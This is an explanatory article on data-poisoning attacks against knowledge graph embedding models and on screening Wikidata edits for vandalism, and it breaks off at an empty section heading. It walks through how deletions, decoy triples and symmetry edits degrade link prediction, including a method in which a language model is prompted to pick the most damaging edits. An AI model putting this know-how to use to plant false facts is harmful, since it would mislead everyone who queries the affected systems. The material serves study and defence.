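# Adversarial Edits to Knowledge Graphs: Detection, Robust Training and Testing

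## Knowledge graphs, the models that learn from them, and who can edit them

A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as three-part statements, such as (Bulgaria, anthem, Mila Rodino). Volunteers edit Wikidata, one of the largest public knowledge graphs, which the Wikimedia Foundation hosts. Search engines, voice assistants and language models use its data. In 2017 someone vandalised Wikidata's entry for Bulgaria. iPhone users who asked Siri, Apple's voice assistant, for the country's national anthem then got the answer "Despacito", a pop hit that year.

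*Siri Thought ‘Despacito’ Was the National Anthem of Bulgaria* (Segarra, 2017) reported the error on Thursday 5 October and noted that Siri was answering correctly again by that morning. It names no cause, and the cause was still unclear when IBTimes UK published *Siri mistakenly said the national anthem of Bulgaria is 'Despacito'*. *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2025) later identified a Wikidata revision (number 593195479) and attributes Siri's answer to it. The revision is public, but its route to Siri is a strong inference rather than a documented fact. On this account, Siri read out a stored value, and no learning was involved.

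Wikidata has had wider accidents of the same kind. On Wikimedia Phabricator, where Wikimedia's developers track bugs and requests, an editor described how "Russia" changed to "mainkra" in thousands of Russian Wikipedia articles one day. Patrollers reverted the change within an hour, but the articles were slow to update and many readers saw it.

### Triples and the models that score them

Each fact in a knowledge graph is a triple of a head entity, a relation and a tail entity. In the example above, Bulgaria is the head, *anthem* is the relation and *Mila Rodino* is the tail. An entity is anything that has its own entry in the graph, such as a country, a song or a protein. A relation is a named type of link that many triples share. Wikidata's terms are entity, property and value, and a value there can also be a number, a date, a pair of coordinates or free text. Most models in this field learn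 only from triples with an entity at both ends.

Public graphs have large gaps. *A Survey of Task-Oriented Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (Niu, Li and Lin, 2025) cites estimates that 75% of the people in Freebase, an older public graph, have no recorded nationality, and that 60% of the people in DBpedia, a graph built from Wikipedia, have no recorded birthplace. The main purpose of the models described here is to fill such gaps. The survey lists COVID-19 drug discovery, bond-market risk supervision and product recommendation among the uses.

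A knowledge graph embedding model assigns a vector (a list of numbers) to every entity and every relation. A scoring function then turns the three vectors of a triple into one number that indicates how plausible the triple is.

TransE, which dates from 2013, treats a relation as a step through space. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attack against Knowledge Graph Embedding*, summarise it as the requirement that **h** + **r** ≈ **t**: start at the head, take the step for the relation, and land near the tail. The score is the negative of the distance by which the step misses:

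f(h, r, t) = −‖**h** + **r** − **t**‖

In an example with two-number vectors (real models use hundreds of numbers), Bulgaria is (1, 2) and *anthem* is (3, −1), so their sum is (4, 1). If Mila Rodino is at (4, 1.5), its distance from that point is 0.5 and its score is −0.5. If Despacito is at (1, 5), its distance is 5 and its score is −5, so the model ranks the correct anthem well above it. TransE has a known weakness with relations that have several right answers. Marie Curie was a physicist and a chemist, but her vector plus the vector for *occupation* gives a single point, so training pulls the vectors for the two professions towards each other.

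DistMult multiplies instead of adding. It takes the first number of each of the three vectors, multiplies them together, does the same at every other position and sums the products:

f(h, r, t) = Σᵢ hᵢ · rᵢ · tᵢ

With Bulgaria at (1, 2), *anthem* at (2, 1) and Mila Rodino at (3, 1), the score is 1·2·3 + 2·1·1 = 8. With Despacito at (−1, 2) instead of Mila Rodino, the score is −2 + 4 = 2. Zhang and colleagues describe DistMult as a simplification of an earlier model, RESCAL. Each relation in RESCAL has a full matrix, and DistMult keeps only the diagonal. Swapping head and tail therefore leaves the score unchanged, so DistMult cannot distinguish "Bulgaria has the anthem Mila Rodino" from the reverse. ComplEx, a later model, removes this symmetry by extending DistMult to complex numbers.

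The vectors start out random. For each triple in the graph, the training program makes one or more false triples by replacing the head or the tail with a randomly drawn entity, as in (Bulgaria, anthem, Mount Everest). This step is called negative sampling. The program then adjusts the vectors so that the real triple scores higher than the false ones. One common loss for TransE is max(0, γ + d − d′), where d is the miss distance for the real triple, d′ is the miss distance for the false one, and γ is a margin chosen by the designer. With γ = 1 and d = 0.5, a false tail at distance 5 adds no loss and leaves the vectors unchanged. A false tail at distance 1.2 adds a loss of 0.3, so the program pushes it away and pulls the real tail closer.

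Here, a "real" triple is just one that is in the training graph, so if a vandal's triple is there from the start, training raises its score like any other's. Bulgaria has one vector for all its triples, so training on a false anthem can also shift the model's scores for Bulgaria's currency or neighbours. Freebase and DBpedia have gaps, so some of the sampled negatives, whose scores training lowers, are true facts that nobody has entered.

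### Measuring link prediction

Researchers judge these models mostly by link prediction. They hold some triples back from training, hide one end of each, and have the model predict the missing entity. For (Bulgaria, anthem, ?), the model scores every entity in the graph as a candidate tail and sorts them by score. Researchers then measure how high the correct answer ranks. They normally remove any other known correct answers first, so that a model isn't penalized for ranking "chemist" above "physicist" for someone who was both.

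Two summary figures appear in nearly every paper. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct answer:

MRR = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1/rankᵢ

Hits@k is the share of queries whose correct answer is among the first k. Suppose a model ranks the correct answers to three queries 1st, 2nd and 10th. The reciprocals are 1, 0.5 and 0.1, so MRR is 1.6/3, or about 0.53. Hits@1 is 1/3, Hits@3 is 2/3 and Hits@10 is 1.

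The two measures respond differently to an attack. If an attacker pushes the first of those answers from rank 1 to rank 2, MRR drops to 0.37 while Hits@10 stays at 1. If the attacker instead pushes the third answer from rank 10 to rank 100, MRR barely moves (to 0.50) but Hits@10 falls to 2/3. Both measures are averages, so anyone who wants to know whether a particular answer is safe has to check that answer directly. In a test of 20,000 queries, an attack that ruins a single chosen answer can lower MRR by at most 0.00005, which is too little to notice.

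Answering some questions requires following a chain of triples. In an example from Niu and colleagues, a system working out David's nationality may have to go from David to San Francisco by *born in*, then to California by *located in*. Such questions are called multi-hop queries, and one false triple anywhere in the chain can make the answer wrong.

### How a false triple gets in

The Bulgaria vandal used open editing. Wikidata receives about ten edits a second, according to Trokhymovych and colleagues, which comes to more than 860,000 a day. Human patrollers cannot read them all, so classifiers help them choose which to read. Locking the most prominent entries could protect them, but the editor who reported the "mainkra" episode found Wikidata's administrators unwilling to do it for long, because many contributors from other Wikimedia projects have little standing on Wikidata and could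 no longer link their new articles to a locked entry.

A second way to change a graph, without editing it directly, is to change the text it is extracted from. DBpedia's software extracts its triples from Wikipedia pages, and many companies run similar extractors over news, reports or scientific papers. GraphRAG, in which a language model answers from a graph extracted from documents, can be altered in the same way. Extractors also introduce errors when nobody has tampered with the text. *Mind The Margins* (Memariani, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) lists extraction errors, vandalism and deliberate manipulation as ways in which wrong facts reach a training graph. It is often impossible to tell from the triple alone which of these happened.

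Knowledge graphs also import data from one another. YAGO, a research graph, is derived automatically from Wikidata, and bots have imported much of Wikidata's content in bulk from other databases. A false triple in a third-party dataset therefore spreads to every graph that imports it. Even after the source is corrected, a downstream copy can keep the error until someone refreshes that copy.

Insiders can edit a graph directly. A curator with write access to a hospital's or bank's internal graph can enter a false triple from a trusted account, and screening that relies on account age will miss it.

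The last route exists only where several organisations train one model together. In federated learning, hospitals that are not allowed to pool their records can each train on their own triples and send the resulting vectors to a central server, which combines them. A dishonest participant can train on invented triples or tamper with the vectors directly. In either case, the other participants have no false triple to inspect.

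### What a threat model has to state

A claim that a system is robust means little without a threat model, which describes the attacker. For knowledge graphs, the threat model specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and edit budget.

Memariani and colleagues divide attacks in the literature by goal into targeted attacks, which aim to change the prediction for one query or triple, and untargeted attacks, which aim to lower accuracy overall. A targeted attacker may want to make a false fact look plausible or a true one implausible. Zhang and colleagues cover both aims. They define the target as a triple absent from the training set, so the attacker manipulates what the model infers, not what the graph already states.

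An attacker may know everything about the model, including its vectors and training code, or see only the scores it returns, or know nothing about it. An attacker who cannot see the model can train surrogate models, which are stand-ins built on similar data, and use them to plan the edits. Memariani and colleagues do this with an ensemble of surrogates when they cannot see the real model's scores. If the graph is public, keeping the model secret probably gives little protection, since anyone can download the same triples.

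Access covers which triples the attacker can change and how. Zhang and colleagues let the attacker both add and delete triples, which fits an openly editable graph. This fits a graph extracted from text less well, because planting one sentence may be enough to add a triple, but deleting one would require removing every sentence that supports it.

The edit budget is the number of changes the attacker can make. Zhang and colleagues fix this number for each target, while Memariani and colleagues set it as a share of all training triples.

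In the Bulgaria case, the four parts are one targeted answer, no knowledge of Siri's internals, the editing rights Wikidata gives to anyone, and a budget of one revision.

A threat model should also specify when the attack happens. Poisoning changes the data that a system learns from or retrieves. Evasion, as the wider literature calls it, leaves that data alone and changes the input at answering time. For example, the attacker might reword a question or misspell a name so that the system looks up the wrong entity. Evasion affects only the altered query, while a poisoned triple affects everyone who asks. If the system looks facts up, as Siri apparently did, reverting the edit is enough once the change has propagated. A trained embedding model keeps the effect in its vectors until someone retrains or corrects it.

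### The test graphs and the real one

Most experiments in this field use two small graphs, FB15k-237 and WN18RR. FB15k-237 is an extract from Freebase with 237 relations and triples about films, people, places and sports teams. WN18RR comes from WordNet, a database of English word meanings, and its triples record, for instance, that one concept is a kind of another. Both are cleaned-up versions of older sets, FB15k and WN18, on which Zhang and colleagues ran their attacks. In the older sets, many test triples were training triples in reverse, so a model could score well by spotting the reversal.

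BigDATAwire (2025) reported that Wikidata had about 116 million items and 16 billion triples in July 2025. By October 2026 it had more than 123 million entities, which include properties and dictionary entries as well as items.

| Graph | Triples | Entities | Triples per entity | A budget of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237 (training set) | 272,115 | 14,541 | 18.7 | 2,721 |
| WN18RR (training set) | 86,835 | 40,943 | 2.1 | 868 |
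| Wikidata, July 2025 | about 16 billion | about 116 million | about 138 | about 160 million |

Wikidata thus has about 59,000 times as many triples as FB15k-237, but this ratio overstates the difference in size. The 16 billion figure comes from a database encoding that splits a statement, with its references and qualifiers, into several triples and also stores labels as triples.

The two test graphs also differ in how many triples they have per entity, which matters for attacks. Each triple links two entities, so the average entity appears in about four triples in WN18RR and about 37 in FB15k-237. Deleting one triple therefore removes roughly a quarter of the triples a model can learn from about the average WN18RR entity, but under 3% for FB15k-237.

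Edit budgets set as a percentage of the graph can be practical for these graphs but impractical for Wikidata. One per cent of WN18RR is 868 triples, which a script could change in an afternoon. Even if Wikidata has only a tenth as many distinct facts as triples, changing 1% of them one at a time would take 16 million edits, more than all of its editors make in two weeks. One person with one account could still make a few changes per target, as in the setting of Zhang and colleagues.

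## How a few edits change a model's answers

A model learns an entity's vector from the triples that contain the entity, so if there are only a few, each one strongly affects the vector. A single well-chosen edit can change an answer, and most research on these attacks is about how to choose that edit.

### How far one triple moves a vector

A simplified TransE shows the size of the effect. Take one entity with n training triples, hold every other vector fixed, leave out negative sampling and use the squared miss distance as the loss. Each triple then fits perfectly when the entity's vector **e** is at one particular point. If the entity is the head of (e, r, t), that point is **t** − **r**. If it is the tail of (h, r, e), the point is **h** + **r**. Writing **a**₁ to **a**ₙ for these points, training minimises

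L(**e**) = Σᵢ ‖**e** − **a**ᵢ‖²

The gradient, 2 Σᵢ (**e** − **a**ᵢ), is zero at the mean of the points, **m** = (1/n) Σᵢ **a**ᵢ. Suppose an attacker adds a false triple that fits perfectly at **b**. The best position becomes

(n**m** + **b**)/(n + 1) = **m** + (**b** − **m**)/(n + 1)

So an entity with n training triples moves 1/(n + 1) of the way from its old position to **b**. The average entity in FB15k-237 has about 37 training triples, so one false triple moves it about 1/38 of the way. In WN18RR the average is about 4, and the entity moves about 1/5 of the way.

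In the earlier TransE example, Bulgaria was at (1, 2), *anthem* was (3, −1) and Despacito was at (1, 5). The vandal's false triple (Bulgaria, anthem, Despacito) would fit perfectly if Bulgaria were at (−2, 6), a distance of 5 from its original position. If Bulgaria already has four triples, adding the false one moves it by 1, to (0.4, 2.8). Despacito's miss distance then falls from 5 to 4, and Mila Rodino's rises from 0.5 to 0.67. If Bulgaria already has 37 triples, it moves by only 0.13.

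The right anthem still ranks first in both cases because its lead was large. Moving the head by a distance δ changes every candidate's miss distance by at most δ, so in this simplified model a correct answer stays first if it leads the runner-up by more than 2δ. Testers can measure that lead before deployment to find answers with a close rival, which are the ones a single triple can overturn.

Real training differs in several ways. The other vectors move too, so Despacito's vector would shift towards the point where the false triple fits, which helps the attacker. The margin loss described earlier gives no weight to triples that already fit well enough, so a badly fitting false triple can count for more than an equal share. On the other hand, TransE normally uses plain distance instead of squared distance, so a distant triple pulls no harder than a near one. Negative samples also push the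 vectors, and DistMult has no such mean. Triple counts also vary widely around the averages, and some FB15k-237 entities have only a few triples.

The dependence on n also holds outside the simplified case. Zhang and colleagues reasoned from the training objective that the more facts an entity has, the less any one neighbour can shift its vector. For the same reason, they attacked entities rather than relations. Freebase has over 30 million entities but only 1,345 relation types, so a typical relation's vector depends on too many triples for a few edits to shift it.

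### Editing next to the target or further away

A 2019 attack first finds the direction in which a small move of the vector for the target triple's head entity would lower the triple's score fastest. It then rates every possible edit by how much it should help that move. The best triples to delete are those that fit well now but would fit badly after the move, because they hold the vector in place. The best triples to add fit badly now but would fit well afterwards. The attacker makes the top-rated edits, up to a set limit.

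One adversarial deletion for each of 100 target triples in WN18 lowered TransE's MRR on those targets from 0.39 to 0.11, while random deletions lowered it only to 0.36. In the denser FB15k, four adversarial deletions per target lowered it from 0.26 to 0.19. Adversarial additions had less effect, even with more edits per target. Six per target lowered the MRR to 0.21 on WN18, and eight per target lowered it to 0.24 on FB15k, the same as random additions.

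Zhang and colleagues also tried indirect edits, which change the triples of a neighbouring entity and rely on training to spread the effect to the target entities. This is meant to hide the attack, since someone who checks only the triples of the two target entities will find nothing wrong, and each further hop multiplies the number of triples to check.

In the simplified model, an indirect attack needs many edits because each one moves the target only slightly. An edit moves a neighbour that has m triples by 1/(m + 1) of the gap. The neighbour supplies just one of the n points whose mean fixes the target entity, so the target moves by 1/(n(m + 1)) of the gap. That is 1/20 if both entities have four triples and about 1/1,400 if both have 37. In the experiments, five indirect deletions per target on WN18 lowered TransE's MRR only from 0.39 to 0.35, and 20 indirect additions lowered it to 0.32.

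### Estimating which triple an answer depends on

Removing each candidate fact in turn and retraining the model is the sure way to find the most damaging deletion, but it takes a full training run per candidate. Instead of retraining, CRIAGE, an attack that Pezeshkpour and colleagues published in 2019, approximates the change in the target's score with a Taylor expansion. It works only on models that multiply vectors, such as DistMult.

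*Adversarial Attacks on Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Instance Attribution Methods* (Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues, 2021) borrows three methods from research on explaining neural networks. Each method scores every triple x near the target triple z by estimating how much x contributed to the prediction of z.

Instance similarity compares the model's representations of the two triples, called feature vectors. In DistMult, a triple's feature vector is the list of products that the model sums. In the earlier example, (Bulgaria, anthem, Mila Rodino) had the products 6 and 2, so its feature vector is (6, 2). The method treats the training triple with the feature vector closest to the target's as the most influential.

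Gradient similarity compares how training on each triple would change the model's parameters. If triples x and z would change the parameters in the same direction, then training on x has also trained the model to predict z.

Influence functions, a technique from robust statistics, add a correction for how the rest of the training data would respond if x were gone:

φ(z, x) = **g**(z)ᵀ **H**⁻¹ **g**(x)

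Here **g** is the gradient of the loss for a triple and **H** is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss.

The attacker can either delete the top-scoring triple or add an altered copy of it. To make the copy, the attacker swaps the entity that the triple does not share with the target for the most dissimilar entity in the graph. This addition is meant to dilute the original triple's influence.

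In the experiments, the attacker could see the whole model and make one edit per target. The targets were up to 100 test triples that the model had ranked first, so MRR started at 1.00. After the edits, Bhardwaj and colleagues retrained the model with the same settings. The table compares their best result for each model with the result of a random edit near the target.

| Graph and model | Random deletion | Best chosen deletion | Random addition | Best chosen addition |
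|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR, DistMult | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| WN18RR, ComplEx | 0.85 | 0.28 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| WN18RR, ConvE | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| WN18RR, TransE | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| FB15k-237, DistMult | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| FB15k-237, ComplEx | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| FB15k-237, ConvE | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| FB15k-237, TransE | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

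Bhardwaj and colleagues report that their attacks degrade MRR by up to 62% more than the baselines. This seems to mean percentage points, because on WN18RR the best deletions cut DistMult's MRR by 75% and random deletions cut it by 13%. CRIAGE, an existing attack, cut it by 27% in the same test, 48 points less than the best deletions. The TransE results for WN18RR deserve little weight because they are all based on the only 15 test triples that TransE ranked first.

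The edits probably caused only part of the drop in the FB15k-237 rows. DistMult's score fell from 1.00 to 0.68 even after 100 random deletions, under 0.04% of the graph's triples. So few random deletions can hardly have caused that. More likely, the targets were triples that one training run happened to rank first, and the next run ranked some of them lower. Compared with random edits, the best chosen deletion lowered DistMult's score by about 0.10 more on FB15k-237 and about 0.62 more on WN18RR. Bhardwaj and colleagues attribute this difference to the number of neighbours: a WN18RR prediction depends on a few triples, while an FB15k-237 prediction probably depends on a group of them, and removing one leaves the others.

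The simplest estimates worked about as well as influence functions on three of the four models and took a tiny fraction of the computing time. The exception was ConvE, a neural network that processes the head and relation together before comparing them with the tail. On WN18RR, instance similarity did no better against ConvE than random deletion, and only the two methods that use gradients found the triples that influenced its predictions.

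### Decoys and the explanation from symmetry

An attacker can also promote a wrong answer without touching the evidence for the right one. In *Poisoning Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Relation Inference Patterns*, Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues (2021) choose a decoy, a false answer to the target query, and add triples from which the model will infer it. They do not add the decoy itself, because the standard evaluation leaves training triples out of the ranking, so an added decoy would not push the right answer down.

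The added triples exploit three regularities that embedding models pick up:

- Symmetry: (x, r, y) implies (y, r, x), as with *married to*.
- Inversion: (x, owns, y) implies (y, owned by, x).
- Composition: (x, born in, y) and (y, located in, z) together suggest (x, nationality, z).

An attacker using symmetry would target the query (Bulgaria, anthem, ?) by adding the triple (Despacito, anthem, Bulgaria). This triple is nonsense, but DistMult gives a triple and its reverse the same score, so training on it raises the score of (Bulgaria, anthem, Despacito) as much as its own.

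The targets were test triples that the model ranked in its top ten. On WN18RR, symmetry edits lowered DistMult's MRR from 0.90 to 0.57, ComplEx's from 0.89 to 0.56 and ConvE's from 0.92 to 0.61. Random edits nearby left all three at 0.84 or above. The effect on FB15k-237 was smaller: symmetry edits lowered ComplEx's MRR from 0.61 to 0.51, and random edits lowered it to 0.54. Inversion edits had little effect on either graph, probably because the graphs' makers had filtered out inverse relations. On the older WN18, which still has those relations, inversion was the strongest attack on ComplEx.

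Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that embedding models are sensitive to symmetry. For DistMult this follows from the formula, but symmetry cannot explain why the same edits cut TransE's MRR on WN18RR from 0.36 to 0.24. A symmetric relation in TransE would need **h** + **r** = **t** and **t** + **r** = **h** at once, which forces **r** to be zero. Their separate explanation for TransE is that the added triple pulls the target's head towards the decoy plus the relation vector, which is the displacement derived above. The attack of Zhang and colleagues, which does not use symmetry, also lowered TransE's MRR to 0.24 in this comparison.

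*Pattern Over-Generalization of Knowledge Graph Embedding* (Kim and Kim, 2026) shows that several distance-based models can extend a pattern from a single instance. The argument is shortest for TransE. If one instance of a composition fits perfectly, then **x** + **r**₁ = **y**, **y** + **r**₂ = **z** and **x** + **r**₃ = **z**, so **r**₁ + **r**₂ = **r**₃. The last equation contains no entities, so the model must apply the pattern to every entity in the graph.

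Kim and Kim found that 88.6% of the composition patterns in WN18RR and 65.3% of those in FB15k-237 have ten or fewer supporting instances. For a few rare patterns, they also compared how well models fit true and false conclusions. In four existing models, the average miss distance for true conclusions was 0.91 to 0.93 times that for false ones, where 1 would mean no separation. The ratio was 0.87 for their own model, PogRE, which applies a pattern more widely the more entities it holds for in the training data.

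This supports the idea that a handful of planted triples can establish a relation pattern, but over-generalisation is not enough to make an attack succeed. In the decoy experiments, composition attacks on TransE were meant to lower the targets' MRR, but on WN18RR it rose from 0.36 to at least 0.53. Bhardwaj and colleagues suspect that the added compositions improved the model's predictions for all triples, including the true answers. Such a broad effect is hard to direct at particular targets. The symmetry attack on DistMult avoids the problem because each added triple raises the score of exactly one decoy, whether or not the model has learned any general rule. Most of Kim and Kim's evidence also concerns composition, and they tested PogRE on link prediction, not on poisoned graphs.

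### Attackers who cannot see the model

Bhardwaj and colleagues' attacks require the attacked model's vectors. *LLMAtKGE* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) instead has a small open-weight language model, Qwen3-8B, choose the edits using only the graph and its text. The prompt contains the target triple, a short numbered list of candidate edits and a worked example, and the language model must pick one number and give its reasons. Because a popular entity has too many triples for one prompt, a filter first cuts the list to the neighbouring triples closest in meaning to the target. For additions, the candidates are entities within three hops that are central to the graph.

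With one deletion per target on WN18RR, the attack left DistMult with an MRR of 0.21, ComplEx with 0.21 and ConvE with 0.14. The strongest earlier attack of this kind, which also uses a language model, left them at 0.29, 0.31 and 0.20. On FB15k-237, the newer attack lowered DistMult's MRR about as much as random deletion did (0.65 against 0.66), but it lowered ConvE's more (0.53 against 0.62). The headline figures slightly overstate the attack's effect because they use the better of two prompt settings for each embedding model.

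Qwen's stated reasons suggest that its attack is strong on WN18RR because it deletes reversed triples. For the target (feverish, derivationally related form, pyrexia), it deleted (pyrexia, derivationally related form, feverish), which states the same fact in reverse. The worked example in the prompt also pointed to a reversed triple, but DistMult still fell to 0.24 without any example, so the hint was not decisive. An attacker who can read the graph can find a reversed triple without access to the model.

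These results are also a reason to be cautious when comparing papers. When Li and colleagues ran the influence-function attack as a baseline, it left ConvE on WN18RR at 0.86, no better than random deletion. Bhardwaj and colleagues had reported 0.22 for the same method, model and graph. The two groups selected their targets differently, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap, so a weak result for an attack may reflect a poor implementation.

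An attacker may also not know which queries matter. In *Untargeted Adversarial Attack on Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2024) try to lower accuracy across all test triples without seeing those triples or the model. They first extract logical rules from the graph, such as the nationality composition above, each with a confidence value. They then delete triples that the most reliable rules imply. To choose which triples to add, they take the least reliable rules, swap one relation for another that often occurs with the same entities, and use the triples that the altered rules imply.

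Their edit budget was 10% of the training triples, about 27,000 in FB15k-237 and 8,700 in WN18RR. On WN18RR, rule-guided deletions lowered DistMult's Hits@10 from 52.9% to 44.9%, while random deletions lowered it to 48.3%. For most models, the rула-guided deletions similarly lowered scores by a few points more than random ones. The drop was much larger for RNNLogic, which itself predicts by rules. Its Hits@10 on WN18RR fell from 52.5% to 36.3%, compared with 46.6% under random deletion. Targeted attacks that Zhao and colleagues adapted to this setting often did less harm on WN18RR than random deletion.

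### Deletions and additions compared

In the single-edit experiments on WN18RR, deletions did much more harm than additions. The best deletions left DistMult at 0.25, while the best additions left it at 0.89. The simplified TransE accounts for only a little of this difference. Deleting a triple that fits perfectly at **a** moves the entity's vector by (**m** − **a**)/(n − 1). For an entity with four triples, that is 1/3 of the distance between **m** and **a**, whereas an addition moves the vector 1/5 of the distance to the point where the new triple fits. But true triples tend to fit near the mean, and an attacker can choose a false triple that fits far from it, so on this arithmetic alone additions could be just as harmful.

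A better explanation is that a deletion can remove the evidence for an answer, while an addition leaves it in place. For DistMult, training on a reversed triple is the same as training on the target, so deleting the reversed triple leaves little evidence for ranking the target highly. If the reversed triple stays, an added false triple has to compete with it. Li and colleagues give the same explanation for the weak effect of their additions on WN18RR, where reversed triples kept supporting the right answer. It also fits the differences between models, since deletions hurt TransE, which cannot use a reversed triple in this way, much less than the other three, although that comparison is based on only 15 targets.

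Effective deletions are also easier to find than effective additions. For any entity in FB15k-237, an attacker can delete at most a few thousand triples but can add about 3.4 million by combining the entity with every relation and every other entity. Attackers sample these candidates or use rules of thumb, so the published additions may be much less damaging than the worst possible ones.

With large budgets, additions can do more damage than deletions, and which does more can depend on the measure. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, additions hurt TransE more than deletions did on FB15k-237. On WN18RR, deletions lowered DistMult's MRR from 0.39 to 0.33, while additions lowered it to 0.24. But Hits@10 was lower after deletions (44.9%) than after additions (47.7%). The false triples apparently pushed right answers out of first place but left many of them in the top ten. Additions were the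 worse attack for a product that shows only one answer. By MRR, additions also did more damage than deletions to four of the seven models on WN18RR.

This matters because additions are the easiest edits for an outsider to make, for instance by planting a sentence in a source text. The benchmark figures for additions probably understate this risk. The evaluation rule filters out training triples, so adding the false answer itself has no effect on the score, and researchers have had to rely on decoys and diluted influence. A deployed system doesn't filter out triples that haven't been identified as false, so an attacker can add the false answer directly, as the Bulgaria vandal did by entering the wrong anthem.

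## Screening edits as they arrive

The first chance to stop a false triple is when the edit arrives. On Wikidata, an edit goes live as soon as the editor saves it, and volunteer patrollers review it afterwards. A detector's scores help patrollers choose which edits to read first. The scores could also trigger automatic reverts, with a much stricter threshold.

### One edit through Graph2Text

Trokhymovych and colleagues built Graph2Text, a detector that estimates the probability that someone will revert an edit. It compares the Wikidata entry before and after the edit and lists every insertion, removal and change. For the edit that replaced Bulgaria's anthem with "Despacito", the list contains only one changed value.

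Wikidata stores entities and properties under codes (Bulgaria is Q219), which are of very little use to a language model. The program therefore replaces each code with its English label and puts the type of change in front, producing roughly "change: Bulgaria, anthem, Mila Rodino, Despacito". About 9% of the codes have no English label, and the program writes "unknown" for those. Edits to names and descriptions are already text, so they need only the prefix.

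A multilingual version of BERT, a small language model with about 178 million parameters, then scores the text. If an edit contains several changes, BERT scores each one and the program averages the scores. A second classifier, CatBoost, computes the final probability from this average and facts about the edit and the editor, such as the age of the account and the time since the entry's previous revision.

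Trokhymovych and colleagues chose a small model because it had to keep up with Wikidata's roughly ten edits per second on servers that had no GPUs for this work in March 2025. They also wanted to avoid undue harm to newcomers, who often leave after someone reverts their edits.

They used edits that people made through Wikidata's own interface between September 2021 and September 2023, and held out the last three months (about 645,000 edits) for testing. They counted an edit as vandalism if someone reverted it. To make this label more reliable, they left out edits reverted by the same person who made them, and edit wars, in which editors keep undoing each other's work. These two filters removed 57.7% of the reverted edits.

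### How much patrollers still have to read

On the held-out edits, Graph2Text reached an AUC of 0.924. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen reverted edit scores higher than a randomly chosen unreverted one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An experienced editor judged 1,000 of the edits and reached a clear verdict on 755. The AUC on those was 0.932, which suggests the result does not depend on errors in the revert labels.

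The filter rate at a fixed recall measures patrollers' work more directly. It is the share of edits they can skip while the rest still contain a given share of the vandalism. To catch 99% of the vandalism, they would have to review 29% of edits with Graph2Text and 55% with ORES, Wikimedia's production model at the time. With Graph2Text, they would have to review only 9% of edits to catch 90%, so raising recall from 90% to 99% more than triples the number of reviews.

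Patrollers would find vandalism less often in practice than the test set suggests. The test set contains every reverted edit that passed the filters but only a sample of the others, so 6.2% of its edits were reverted. *Overview of the Wikidata Vandalism Detection Task at WSDM Cup 2017* (Heindorf, Potthast and colleagues, 2017) puts vandalism at about 0.2% of Wikidata edits. At that rate, 100,000 edits contain about 200 cases of vandalism, and patrollers who review 29,000 of those edits to find 198 cases would read about 145 good edits for each bad one.

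The workload figures are also approximate because the published results are slightly inconsistent. If 6.2% of the edits were reverts, the filter rates at 70%, 90% and 99% recall would imply an AUC of at least 0.95, well above the reported 0.924.

### Earlier detectors and the editor's identity

Most earlier detectors relied heavily on who made the edit. *Vandalism Detection in Wikidata* (Heindorf, Potthast and colleagues, 2016) introduced WDVD, which uses 47 hand-designed features of an edit's content and context. *Building Automated Vandalism Detection Tools for Wikidata* (Sarabadani, Halfaker and Taraborelli, 2017) described the ORES classifier and reported that it caught 89% of vandalism while cutting the amount patrollers had to read by 98%.

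This test had a lower recall target and easier data than the later comparison, which makes its result look far better than ORES's 55% there. Trusted editors had made 92% of the edits in the sample, and the labels counted none of those as vandalism, even if someone had reverted them. ORES also had the editor's status as an input, so it could rule out nine edits in ten on that alone. Without the editor features, no threshold let patrollers skip any edits and still catch 75% of the vandalism.

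At the WSDM Cup 2017, a competition at a web search and data mining conference, five teams submitted detectors that had to score edits in near real time. The organisers' corpus had 82 million edits, and the best entry reached an AUC of 0.947. This score is not directly comparable with Graph2Text's because the test edits and labels were different.

Vandalism detectors can score the same edit very differently depending on who made it. *Debiasing Vandalism Detection Models at Wikidata* (Heindorf, Scholten and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of two editors, one anonymous and one registered, who both recorded Cologne as the place of death of Guido Westerwelle, a former German foreign minister. WDVD gave the anonymous editor's edit a vandalism score of 0.0908 and the registered editor's 0.0001. Averaged over all harmless edits, anonymous editors' scores were 311 times as high as registered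 editors' with WDVD and 133 times as high with ORES. FAIR-S, a detector that ignores the editor, reduced the ratio to 12 and still reached an AUC of 0.963.

Human reviewers showed a similar bias. In a hand-checked set of harmless edits, they wrongly reverted 103 of the 126 made by anonymous editors but only 42 of the 977 made by registered editors. A detector trained on reverts therefore learns from these mistakes too.

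Trokhymovych and colleagues measured fairness in two ways. The flag ratio is the rate at which a model flags one group's edits divided by the rate for the other group. The AUC gap is the difference in how well the model ranks the two groups' edits, and should be close to zero.

| Model | Flag ratio, anonymous to registered | AUC gap, anonymous and registered | Flag ratio, new to experienced | AUC gap, new and experienced |
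|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORES | 5.69 | 0.035 | 1.37 | 0.193 |
| Graph2Text | 4.43 | 0.010 | 1.24 | 0.096 |
| Content features only | 2.07 | 0.040 | 1.08 | 0.027 |

Anonymous editors vandalise more often than registered editors (9% of edits against 0.03% in the 2019 study's data), so a flag ratio above 1 is not unfair in itself. The AUC gap for new editors is more worrying. Graph2Text halves it, but still ranks new editors' edits noticeably less accurately than those of experienced editors.

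The version that uses only the content of the edit is fairer on three of the four measures. It performed about as well as a version that uses only facts about the edit and editor, but Graph2Text, which combines the two, performed significantly better than either. Trokhymovych and colleagues chose the combination because it is more accurate and still works when content features are missing.

### The live service

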